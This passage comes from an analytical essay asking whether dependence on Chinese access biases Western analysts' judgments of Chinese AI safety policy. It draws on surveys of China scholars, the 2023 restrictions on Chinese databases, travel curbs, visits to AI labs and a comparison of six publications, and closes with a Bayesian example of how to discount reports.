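In 2018, 67 per cent of respondents considered their research at least somewhat sensitive, but 68 per cent had never had a direct indication of this from the Chinese government. Newland found an even wider gap between concern and experience, with 50 teachers worried about visas and two who had had difficulty with them.

China's borders were closed for much of the period she asked about, and very few scholars applied for visas between 2020 and late 2022, which explains part of the gap she found. Calculating a refusal rate from the two cases would require knowing how many of the 144 had applied. A scholar who has spent ten years learning Chinese could also reasonably worry about a 5 per cent chance of visa trouble, even if few scholars have had any.

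When police question one scholar, the survey records one incident, but everyone in her department may hear about it. Judging by the 2018 figures for contacts with colleagues, warnings often arrive second-hand. A scholar who has heard from a friend that officials dislike her topic may still truthfully answer that nobody in the government has told her so.

The remaining gap may exist because the threat is serious and scholars avoid it by being careful, or because the threat is small and scholars exaggerate it. Incident counts are consistent with both explanations.

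Two hypothetical fields of 1,000 scholars each illustrate why. In both, 300 scholars fear losing a visa over a project they have in mind, and 10 have lost one over such a project. In the first field, 280 of the 300 gave up their projects, and half of the 20 who went ahead lost their visas. In the second, all 300 went ahead, and only about 3 per cent lost their visas. A survey that asked only about fears and refusals would find 30 per cent afraid and 1 per cent refused in both fields. Defenders of the scholars would call the fear overblown in both, which is true only of the second.

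Asking about abandoned projects would distinguish the two fields, because a survey would find 280 in one and none in the other. The real surveys included this question, and 15.5 per cent of respondents in 2018 and 10.5 per cent in Japan reported abandoning projects. Those shares are too high for a field in which everyone goes ahead regardless of the risk. But nobody knows what would have happened to these people if they had continued. They may have been right to stop, or they may have given up good projects over a risk of one in a hundred.

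The two readings can both be true if the vague rules that Link described work partly by making scholars overestimate the danger. Newland similarly argues that widespread anxiety after a few incidents may show that the Chinese strategy works, rather than that scholars are irrational. Her explanation is plausible, but her questionnaire cannot distinguish fear produced by that strategy from fear produced by exaggerated newspaper stories.

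The Japanese data contain one clue that fear has some basis in experience. Scholars who had met obstacles themselves were more likely to take precautions, and this was the strongest predictor Ito's team found. The team interprets this as scholars learning from repression. Another possible explanation is that scholars who interview officials about sensitive subjects need more precautions from the start and also run into more obstacles.

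Surveys would be more useful if they measured the risk for scholars who had sought access. They could ask how many visas a scholar had applied for, on what stated topics, and how many arrived in time, with similar questions about archives and interviews. Greitens and Truex hoped that better numbers would keep scholars from either exaggerating or ignoring the danger. Their archive figures are a step toward measuring the risk for those who sought access, because they exclude people who don't use archives. But their visa figure includes everyone except Chinese citizens, whether or not they had applied.

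### What questionnaires can't detect

None of the four surveys compared what scholars believed with what they published. The questions covered incidents, precautions, worries and opinions about the field. A respondent could report dropping a project, but no question established whether her published articles were more favourable to the Chinese government than her evidence supported. The surveys therefore give fairly good evidence of topic avoidance, some evidence of source protection, and almost none of softer wording or changed conclusions in print.

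Asking scholars directly would not entirely solve this problem. A scholar who had altered her findings would have to admit to something her colleagues despise, and if her caution had become the habit Link described, she might not be aware of it. Surveys could also overstate self-censorship, since a scholar who has heard for years that her field censors itself may start to describe ordinary tact as self-censorship.

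The surveys also lack a comparison with people who study other countries. An earlier and broader survey of British academics, reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scholars ‘more likely to self-censor’ when teaching Chinese students*, includes such a comparison. In it, 41 per cent of China specialists reported self-censoring when they taught students from authoritarian countries, compared with 39 per cent of Africa specialists and 33 per cent of specialists on European states. Most of the self-censorship that China specialists reported might therefore have occurred whatever they taught. The survey concerned teaching, and the comparison could look quite different for research.

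Researchers would learn more from blind ratings of published articles if they also knew what the writers privately believed. They could ask specialists, in confidence, how effective a particular Chinese policy is, and compare the answers with what the same people published about it that year. If the published judgments were consistently more favorable, that would be evidence that the specialists soften their views in print. But the most cautious specialists would be the least likely to give a researcher a record of their private views.

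Both surveys mostly covered academics. Staff of think tanks and nonprofits made up 37 of the 562 respondents in 2018, or about 7 per cent. In the Japanese survey, about 29 respondents, or 8 per cent, worked for research institutes or think tanks. Ito's team found that think-tank researchers in this small group reported greater risks than university scholars did, and suggested that policy-relevant institutions may attract more scrutiny. Neither team published separate results for people who study AI. The ranking of pressures may also not apply to think-tank analysts, because tenure and promotion ranked highest in 2018 and most of these analysts are not trying to get tenure.

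## What analysts of Chinese AI safety depend on

Nobody seems to have surveyed analysts of Chinese AI safety about self-censorship. But their publications show how they work, and so roughly what they would lose if China shut them out. The last column of this table is an estimate based on those publications.

| Kind of analyst | What they need from China | Who can withdraw it | How far the work could continue |
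|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank analyst who reads Chinese documents | Open websites, databases | The internet regulator, database companies | Mostly, with gaps |
| Technical analyst of Chinese AI models | Downloadable models, company publications, job postings | AI companies, export-control officials | Mostly, while companies keep publishing |
| University scholar of Chinese technology policy | Databases, visas, interviews, host institutions | Database companies, consulates, interviewees, hosts | Reading could continue, fieldwork could not |
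| Writer or analyst who visits laboratories and conferences | Visas, invitations, staff willing to talk | Consulates, organizers, companies | Commentary from abroad only |
| Organizer of unofficial dialogues | Chinese experts who are free to meet | The experts, their employers, officials who approve travel | Hardly at all |
| Organization based in China | Permission to operate, an office, local staff and partners | Chinese authorities | Only by moving abroad |

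The incentives that researchers found among China scholars probably apply least to the first two groups. An analyst in Washington who reads regulations on a ministry's website has little access that an official could take away from her alone, since closing the site to foreigners would shut out everyone else abroad too.

Technical analysts can also learn a lot without travelling. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks trends in AI, studied 1,604 Chinese AI job postings. Its best guess was that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the initial training of large models, though the postings couldn't show how much computing power a company has. In July 2026, practitioners in Shanghai told a conference attendee much the same about training, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field notes for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo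 and colleagues, 2026).

Technical analysts rely on Chinese companies to release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models.

Analysts learn some things only in conversation. In spring 2026 a group of American and British AI writers and researchers spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud and other companies. Technicians at Moonshot argued that AI safety research was "overrated", according to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by an analyst then at the China Media Project. Moonshot would be unlikely to say that in a press release. Without the visit, outsiders might have thought better of the company's attitude to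 safety, so losing access can also make published judgments too favourable.

Organizers of unofficial dialogues have more to lose, and they may also hold back criticism for a reason that has little to do with their careers. If they believe that meetings between scientists make a catastrophe less likely, they would probably think everyone would be worse off if a harsh paragraph lost them the next meeting. That motive is more respectable than wanting to keep a visa, but readers still don't get the criticism.

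Concordia AI's staff in Beijing live under Chinese law, but the organization has still published reservations about official policy. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, said in a *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference that it was unclear how an official action plan would move forward, because the government hadn't publicly identified anyone to implement it. The criticism is mild, but it concerns enforcement, which a frightened writer might have avoided mentioning.

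Some AI analysts can also switch to another subject, an option Holz thought China scholars lack. Those who came from AI research can go back to writing about American companies, but China specialists who moved into AI have fewer alternatives.

### The databases that closed in 2023

The clearest known case of China reacting to AI-related research affected thousands of people who had nothing to do with it. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration told Chinese data providers to restrict what overseas users could see of company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. That is the account in a Wall Street Journal report which Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote at length in *China’s Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, an issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter. Four services changed most visibly:

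| Service | What it holds | What overseas users lost |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI | Academic publications and statistics | Dissertations, conference proceedings, patents, statistical yearbooks, the population census |
| Qichacha | Company records | Access without a Chinese phone number |
| Tianyancha | Company records | Access from outside mainland China |
| Wind | Financial and economic data | Detailed data on Chinese companies |

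CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland, according to The China Project. One was Georgetown University, the home of CSET.

In May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions. It named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. Three pieces of research had apparently alarmed officials.

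None of the three items was about AI safety. The first was *Silicon Twist*, a CSET policy brief of June 2022. It analysed thousands of purchasing records to find out how the Chinese military obtains American-designed chips for training AI models. It also described steps the US government could take to cut off the supply, as Bloomberg noted in its summary of the Journal's report. The second was CSET's catalogue of Chinese programmes for recruiting scientists and students, compiled partly from CNKI. The third was testimony on the Chinese military's use of AI that Elsa Kania of CNAS gave to a congressional commission in 2019.

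Some Chinese officials complained that Washington think tanks had mined public data to justify a hard line on China, including limits on high-tech sales. The United States blocked exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, four months after the brief *Silicon Twist* appeared. The timing helps explain the complaint, but it doesn't show that the brief influenced the decision.

The studies were probably one of several causes of the restrictions. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and a CSET spokeswoman said the center did not know what had triggered them. The regulator had begun enforcing rules on data exports in September 2022, and in the same months the authorities were raiding foreign consultancies and expanding the anti-espionage law. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes the closures both as part of a general system of data regulation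 and as a direct response to the think tanks. Kania's testimony, at least, had gone unpunished for four years by then.

CSET's director of external affairs said the disruption was dismaying but "will not discourage us from doing our work." Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, promised in a statement of 8 May to continue "undaunted" and to keep analysing Chinese policies and practices (Scharre 2023). Three months after the closures, CSET told The China Project that its research had continued.

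Analysts also argued that China's data restrictions hurt China itself. CSET staff wrote in Time that their work was balanced, and that closing the data would strengthen foreign analysts with one-sided views. They asked the Party to reconsider, though in the same article they called for American policies to counter Chinese authoritarianism. In CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), Scharre wrote that the restrictions made both countries less safe.

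These replies show how the institutions wanted to be seen, since a think tank could hardly announce that it would be more careful in future. Counting each institution's studies of Chinese military procurement before and after April 2023 would be more informative. Even a sharp fall could reflect lost access rather than self-censorship, because analysts who can no longer see the purchasing records can't write about them, however willing they are.

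Researchers who made an effort could still get much of the data. They could connect through a Chinese internet address or buy files from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Companies such as Datenna, a Dutch firm that works mainly for the US government, sold information on Chinese businesses. Vilma Seeberg, an education scholar at Kent State University, told Times Higher Education that if much more of CNKI closed, foreigners would have to go back to asking contacts in China to take risks to send them data. A researcher who does that could get her contact into trouble, which gives her a new reason to be careful about what she publishes.

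### Why a penalty for everyone deters an author less

A visa ban affects one person, but when a database closes over a paper, people who never wrote anything sensitive lose access too. An analyst who avoids sensitive topics may therefore still lose access because of a stranger's work.

In the earlier illustration, a scholar values access at 100 and a critical paragraph at 3. Suppose twenty analysts use the same database, and each critical paper has a 5 per cent chance of provoking the authorities. If they respond by barring the author, her expected loss is 5, which is more than the 3 she would gain, so she doesn't publish.

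The calculation changes if they respond by closing the database to all twenty. If all twenty publish, the chance that it closes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and if she alone holds back, it is still 62 per cent. Her expected loss from publishing is therefore about 2, which is less than the 3 she gains. But the expected loss to all twenty from her publishing is about 38, so her colleagues have good reason to ask her to stop.

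Mark Witzke, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back from using open data, because somebody will use it eventually.

There is no public evidence that colleagues pressured the authors at CSET or CNAS. In the ChinaTalk newsletter, Jordan Schneider praised them by name and recommended their work to young scholars, but he was a fellow at CNAS, so he isn't a neutral witness. Any complaints from historians who lost their dissertations database would probably have been private.

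### Which AI subjects are sensitive

The Chinese government wants foreigners to hear about some of its work on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in DigiChina's *Forum*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes, presents itself as China's representative in this field. It seeks exchanges with safety institutes abroad, according to Tsinghua University.

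China welcomes foreign scientists who warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Shanghai conference in 2025, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. A year later, Yoshua Bengio called for mandatory safety verification at the same event, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026).

An analyst who reports that Chinese leaders worry about loss of control is therefore unlikely to lose a visa over it. The risk is greater for anyone who studies the military's use of AI, as the database case suggests. Surveillance and censorship are also sensitive, because research on them soon leads to Xinjiang or to the Party's control of information. China's sanctions on MERICS followed a dispute about Xinjiang. However, nobody has published a list of AI topics that have caused people to lose access.

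Chinese media offer an indirect guide to where the boundary lies. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 61 mainland sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Of these sources, 85 per cent summarized the essays neutrally, including the warnings about catastrophe, but only 43 per cent mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat.

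The study attributes most of these cuts to editors' own choices, and some editors may have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. Chinese editors also face risks that an analyst in London doesn't. Still, the pattern suggests that people in China can discuss quite openly how AI might escape human control, provided they don't ask what the Party might do with AI.

If safety is a welcome subject, people who study it should rarely avoid topics, and any softening would show up in other ways. A writer could describe China's mandatory tests of AI models accurately but leave out that the testers mostly check for forbidden political content. A writer could also interpret official intent generously. Arcesati wrote that Xi's speech did not make clear whether China's leaders share the worries of the international safety community. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the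 conference, called the same remarks "groundbreaking".

Alvin Wang Graylin attended too and came back much more sceptical, so we can't infer that access had softened Triolo's view. Graylin reported that regulators still cared mainly about controlling information, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with them. Both men published their notes in the same Asia Society collection.

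### Chinese experts who can't travel freely

Since 2025 the authorities have made it harder for some Chinese AI experts to go abroad. In March that year officials in Beijing, Shanghai and other technology centres were warning leading researchers and executives to avoid the United States, though there was no formal ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report that GZERO Media (2025) summarizes. The officials feared that travellers would reveal technical progress, or that the American government would detain them to use as leverage in negotiations.

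By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the authorities extended the requirement to spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who could not say how many people the rules cover.

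Since 15 September 2026, published regulations have allowed Chinese authorities to stop citizens they consider a threat to technological security from leaving the country. People who return after breaking the law abroad in a way that harms national security or interests can also be banned from leaving for six months to three years, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

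This probably increases foreign analysts' access dependence. An organizer who could once invite a Chinese engineer to Geneva may have to meet him in Shanghai, which requires permission to enter China, or talk online, where he is likely to be more guarded. Protecting sources also becomes more pressing, because the engineer and his family could lose their right to travel over an indiscreet quotation. But the reported curbs target people with commercially or militarily valuable knowledge, and it isn't clear that they apply to the academics who attend most dialogues on AI safety.

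### Inside the conferences and laboratories

Some Chinese experts find it harder to leave the country, but foreigners have had little trouble getting into Chinese AI events. The 2026 Shanghai conference drew representatives of 102 countries and international organizations, according to the official count in China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Triolo spoke on a panel there and joined discussions on the sidelines, and a Huawei engineer explained the company's new computing system to him. The group that toured laboratories that spring saw an unusually large part of the industry. In *Eight Days in China*, White, a member of the group, lists nine AI companies, a Tsinghua laboratory and three robotics start-ups.

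The group's access did not guarantee candid answers. China Chatbot warned readers that the people the group met were doing their best to make a good impression. Some meetings took place in conference rooms, where the visitors felt like foreign dignitaries, and "these were not the rooms for sensitive questions". Those meetings revealed little about how the companies deal with the internet regulator. The most interesting claim on that subject, that the regulator was keeping its distance for the time being, came from a late-night conversation.

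One exchange shows how a visitor can come away with a misleading answer. A well-respected Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers were concerned because any individual could now push frontier AI forward. The newsletter's author asked whether the expert was concerned about open-source models, which make this possible. The expert paused, said "no", and added that open source helps developing countries, which is also the official position. The newsletter reported the pause, but an analyst who quoted only the answer would mislead readers even though the quotation was accurate.

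The companies had their own reasons to welcome the group. An unnamed person who met the group told The Beijing News that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice them. This resembles the management of foreign friends that Brady described, but with the aim of attracting customers. American AI companies also court influential writers.

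The June detention of Min Zin, the Myanmar specialist, may also worry some visitors. He runs a think tank and had often written about China's influence in his native country, according to NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026). His work had no connection with AI, but many AI analysts also work for think tanks and travel on academic invitations, and they can't be certain what he did differently from them.

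### Other reasons for a favourable view

An analyst may write favorably about Chinese AI safety because she believes what she writes, not because she is afraid. The evidence may have persuaded her. Many people in the field also believe that the two countries need to cooperate to avoid a disaster, and someone with that belief will tend to look for signs that China is a willing partner and may read them too generously.

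Hospitality can have a similar effect. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who was on the laboratory tour, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he was returning "with great humility" and described how moving it was to "be so welcomed". Because he said so openly, readers can take it into account. Analysts might well feel warmly towards their hosts even if they could never be refused a visa.

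Funding is harder to assess. A foundation that pays for dialogues presumably hopes they are useful, and a consultancy may have clients who do business in China. Either situation could give an analyst a financial reason to be optimistic. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a funder asking for a kinder account of Chinese AI safety.

Selective invitations can make access appear to soften analysts' views even if no analyst changes what they write. Suppose that 50 of 100 analysts take a favourable view of Chinese AI safety policy, and organizers in Shanghai invite 20 analysts, 15 of whom are favourable. Then 75 per cent of the invited analysts are favourable, against 44 per cent of the rest. The analysts held these opinions before they were invited, but a critic who compares the two groups might mistakenly conclude that access had corrupted them. Hinton and Bengio, for example, had publicly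 stated their views on AI risk long before they spoke in Shanghai.

These explanations predict different things. An analyst who fears losing access should be more critical in private than in print, while one who believes in cooperation should say much the same in both. If selection is responsible, an analyst's writing should be equally favourable before and after her first invitation. If hospitality is responsible, her opinion should change after the trip, both in private and in print. If funding has an effect, it should appear when she changes employers. Nobody appears to have made these comparisons for analysts of Chinese AI safety.

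### What analysts themselves say about access

Straton Papagianneas was studying technology and governance in China for a doctorate at Leiden University when the CNKI database restricted access. He told The China Project that he would not compromise the integrity of his work out of fear of losing access. He still had the parts of the database that mattered most to him, so the restriction was not a strong test of his resolve.

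Irene Zhang wrote in the ChinaTalk newsletter that Western institutions were unlikely to accept if Beijing offered access in return for narrower research aims. That may be right about an explicit offer, which a director would have to approve and might have to defend in public. But Beijing would not need to make one if analysts guessed what it wanted and adjusted on their own, as Link thought China scholars did.

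China Chatbot published several things that the hosts might not have liked, including the remark about safety research and a comment that the cliché about America innovating and China imitating was still useful. In the same issue, the author announced a move to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank known for its criticism of Beijing. The new job may have given the author less reason to worry about the next invitation. On the other hand, the author had spent two years writing about censorship in Chinese AI models and had still got into the laboratories.

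None of these people admits to having softened a judgment about Chinese AI. Most of those who have spoken about access work mainly from documents and data, so losing access would hurt them relatively little. Organizers of dialogues and staff of organizations in China don't seem to have said publicly whether access affects what they write. If it does, saying so could put their access at risk.

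## What the published work on Chinese AI safety shows

If fear of losing access softens writing about Chinese AI safety, analysts with more to lose should sound more favourable or leave out findings that would annoy Beijing. No published survey of these analysts or systematic comparison of their work seems to exist, but six publications from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough check. This small sample was chosen by hand because the writers deal with similar questions and depend on China to different degrees, so it can't show how common softening is.

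Concordia AI has the most to lose because its office is in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of its newsletter from late 2025, covers official documents and academic essays. In May 2026, Concordia AI released a quarterly report on the risks of leading AI models. According to the headline, safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety" had stagnated.

The Carnegie Endowment published two of the other texts. Sheehan wrote his 2024 article mostly from public statements and documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association and drew on dozens of interviews. In October 2025 the same three researchers published a shorter article based largely on that paper, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

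In July 2025 Alex Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, wrote about political content in China's AI safety standards. He used published documents and publicly available chatbots, so he needed little access that Beijing could deny.

| Text | Main judgment | Most critical finding about China | What it leaves out or barely covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, newsletter, late 2025 | Experts are paying more attention to extreme AI risks, but political leaders show less interest | A state think tank gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority | The political content that Chinese tests look for |
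| Concordia AI, risk monitoring, May 2026 | Misuse safeguards are improving, but loss-of-control safety is not | None in the headline, which concerns developers worldwide | Political content, which is not one of the monitored risks |
| Sheehan, 2024 | Evidence is mounting that China shares concerns about catastrophic risks | Leaders worry at least as much about falling behind the United States | How tests for political content work |
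| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | The new association is a real advance for Chinese safety advocates, with little power at home so far | It has no staff or budget of its own and doesn't test models | Detail on the political tests that companies must pass |
| AI Frontiers, October 2025 | There are promising signs but little substantive action | No Chinese company has fulfilled the international safety commitments it signed | Political content |
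| China Media Project, July 2025 | "AI safety" in China puts political security first | Official standards treat some discussion of human rights and Taiwan as a danger | Chinese research on catastrophic risks |

### Criticism from people with something to lose

Concordia AI's newsletter includes several findings that do not flatter China. Its opening summary reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI also found it "surprising" that CAICT's 58-page report did not discuss how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's own president had publicly stressed those risks.

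The newsletter also covered CAICT's tests of 15 Chinese coding models, in which people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The result is embarrassing for the models' developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are among the best known in China. But Concordia AI risked little by repeating it in English, because CAICT had already published it.

A comment on the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organizes, is better evidence against softening because Concordia AI made it in its own name. An expert group at the conference had warned about risks to human survival, but Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. It concluded that experts were driving the discussion, and not yet the top political leadership.

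Elsewhere the newsletter gave officials the benefit of the doubt. In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that warned about AI and dangerous chemicals but did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Concordia AI suggested that the government might simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on chemicals it had helped host. It supported this interpretation by pointing out that other Chinese government bodies had mentioned AI-related biological and nuclear risks.

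The May 2026 headline about loss of control is less critical of China than it sounds. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. A finding about all of them is safer to publish in Beijing than one about Chinese companies alone. In July Concordia AI launched the new version of the platform at the Shanghai AI conference, so the organizers evidently did not object to the project. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

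Singer and colleagues depended on people in China for their interviews but still published some unwelcome conclusions. They thought the Chinese government had backed the association mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions. The association's website was only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. They suggested the difference might be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

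They also set a test that China could fail and later returned to it, when authors who wanted to please their contacts could have let the subject drop. In June 2025 they wrote that the Shanghai conference in July would show how seriously the country's leaders took extreme AI risks and whether concrete commitments would follow. In October they reported that China had so far built "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system."

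These findings count against blanket softening, the idea that analysts who depend on access publish nothing unwelcome, but they are compatible with selective softening. Concordia AI's staff might have toned down a harsher comment about the World Internet Conference before publication, and readers would have no way of knowing.

### One pledge, several readings

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments released by an industry alliance. Singer and Colville both wrote about this pledge, so their differences are easier to see.

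In an article that Colville quotes, Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. In June 2025, he and his co-authors called the commitments a clear victory for Chinese advocates of AI safety, though they did not know whether shared international standards would follow.

Their October article was more sceptical. Companies had repeated and slightly expanded the pledge in Shanghai that July, but DeepSeek was notably absent. None of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge, launched at the 2024 Seoul summit, had fulfilled it. The researchers added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

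In his China Media Project article, Colville read the December pledge alongside standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards. Colville concluded that the companies' talk of safety probably referred to a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

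Colville has good evidence about what companies must test before they launch a model, but weaker evidence about what they meant by the pledge. A company that makes its chatbot avoid discussing Taiwan can also check whether the chatbot would help someone build a weapon. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave no information on any, while Alibaba's recommended some and praised the government's work. Three answers illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs. Singer's evidence for a consensus was also limited, because it was largely promises that were easy to sign.

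Both men could have reached their conclusions without being afraid of anyone, because they gave weight to different documents. Colville did point out that two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. A suspicious reader might think the Carnegie researchers wanted to spare their co-authors embarrassment, but they may also have learned from them that some Chinese experts were sincerely worried.

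### What the omissions can show

The most obvious omission from the texts is political censorship. Concordia AI's newsletter repeated CAICT's observation that Chinese evaluations focus more than foreign ones on compliance with "domestic laws, policies, and values". Colville found sample test questions that treated Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity and some academic research as a possible form of extremism. Someone who read only Concordia AI's sentence would probably not guess that the tests include such questions.

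Concordia AI's choice of subjects shows a similar pattern. The front page of its newsletter lists 12 posts from late May to late October 2026, and none of the headlines or subheadings mentions censorship or political content. Self-censorship by an organization in Beijing could explain this, but so could a focus on catastrophic risks and readers who want to know about cyberattacks and loss of control. Whether Concordia AI softened the vague sentence about values depends on what its staff think of the tests, which they don't seem to have said publicly.

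The Carnegie researchers' work allows a better check because they covered the same subject twice. In June 2025 they wrote that China's 2023 rules on generative AI required evaluations "focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive content." They left this out of their AI Frontiers article four months later. They can't have been afraid to say something they had already published under their own names, so they probably cut it for length or because it didn't fit the argument. Anyone who had seen only the shorter article might have suspected self-censorship.

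Sheehan also explained that China's early rules on algorithms required evaluations meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive material. He then returned to catastrophic risks, the subject of his article.

Colville, conversely, wrote almost nothing about Chinese research on catastrophic risks, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing them at the time of the July 2025 conference. He worked for a group that studies Chinese media and wanted to correct what he saw as too rosy a picture, so his omission need not be hawkflation, which would mean leaving the research out to impress hawks in Washington. He can fairly treat biological weapons as outside his subject if Concordia AI can do so with censorship.

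Some facts are missing from analysts' work because the analysts don't have them. Colville wrote in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a 2026 newsletter article, that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. An analyst who doesn't mention a company's failed safety test may not know about it.

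### What "serious" means

Other recent writers disagree about whether China takes AI safety seriously, partly because they mean different things by it. Kendra Schaefer of the advisory firm Trivium China argues that it does, but that Beijing won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She made this argument on the firm's podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, recorded after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. But the episode also presents China's handling of COVID-19 as a reason to expect that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident.

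Kyle Chan (2026) wrote in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social risks, including chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. He believes that many safety researchers wrongly assume China shares their worries. If he is right, some analysts judge Chinese policy too favourably because they project their own concerns onto Chinese officials, and they would do so even if their visas were never at risk. Chan did see limited signs that Beijing was starting to take large-scale threats more seriously.

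Wang (2026) was more concerned about the controls themselves. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, she argued that the Party's information control is built into Chinese models and can spread around the world with them.

*China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a ChinaTalk article by a former Beijing resident, argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money. It describes as too simple both the claim that China doesn't care about AI risk and the claim that it has been won over. Chinese law requires charities to work under the Party's leadership, and independent AI safety work has almost no funding. Many people in Beijing wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could not make a career of it.

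Whether these facts show that China is serious about AI safety depends on whether the reader cares most about leaders' speeches, what regulators test for, or how many people are paid to work on the problem. Anyone who scored these texts only as favourable or critical might mistake different definitions of seriousness for bias.

### An illustration of how to discount a report

Even so, a reader who suspects softening has to decide how much a favourable report should change her mind. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes one agreed meaning of "serious". The reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that China is serious about AI safety. Unbiased analysts call China serious 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 30 per cent of the time if it is not.

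In a hypothetical example, 100 analysts write about a China that is serious about AI safety and 100 write about a China that isn't. The first group writes 90 favourable reports and 10 critical ones, and the second writes 30 favourable and 70 critical. Of the 120 favourable reports, 90 are right, so a favourable report raises the reader's belief that China is serious from 50 to 75 per cent. Only 10 of the 80 critical reports come from the first group, so a critical report lowers that belief from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

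If fear of losing access turns half of all critical judgments into favourable ones, the first group writes 95 favourable reports and the second writes 65. A favourable report then raises the reader's belief only to 59 per cent (95 out of 160). The two groups write 5 and 35 critical reports, so a critical report still lowers that belief to 12.5 per cent (5 out of 40).

The opposite pressure is to sound tough on China. If it turns half of the favourable judgments into critical ones, the groups write 45 and 15 favourable reports, and a favourable report is as convincing as before. They also write 55 and 85 critical reports, so a critical report lowers the reader's belief only to 39 per cent.

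| Pressure on analysts | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 12.5% |
| Half of critical judgments become favourable | 59% | 12.5% |
| Half of favourable judgments become critical | 75% | 39% |
| A quarter change in each direction | 64% | 33% |
| Half change in each direction | 50% | 50% |

The reports in the last row are no more informative than coin tosses. Two equal and opposite pressures therefore don't restore an accurate picture, even if the total number of favourable reports looks about right.

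Nobody knows whether fear has changed any judgments about Chinese AI safety, or what share it has changed. The share of China scholars who have dropped projects can't be used as an estimate, because a dropped project produces no judgment. The share of changed judgments matters a good deal. If fear made only a tenth of critical judgments favourable, a favourable report would still raise the reader's belief to 71 per cent.

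Readers can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Two independent favourable reports would raise belief to 90 per cent if no critical judgments were softened and to 68 per cent if half were. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest based their AI Frontiers article largely on their Carnegie paper, so the two are not independent reports. Analysts who attend the same dialogues and interview the same few experts in Beijing may also be less independent than they look.

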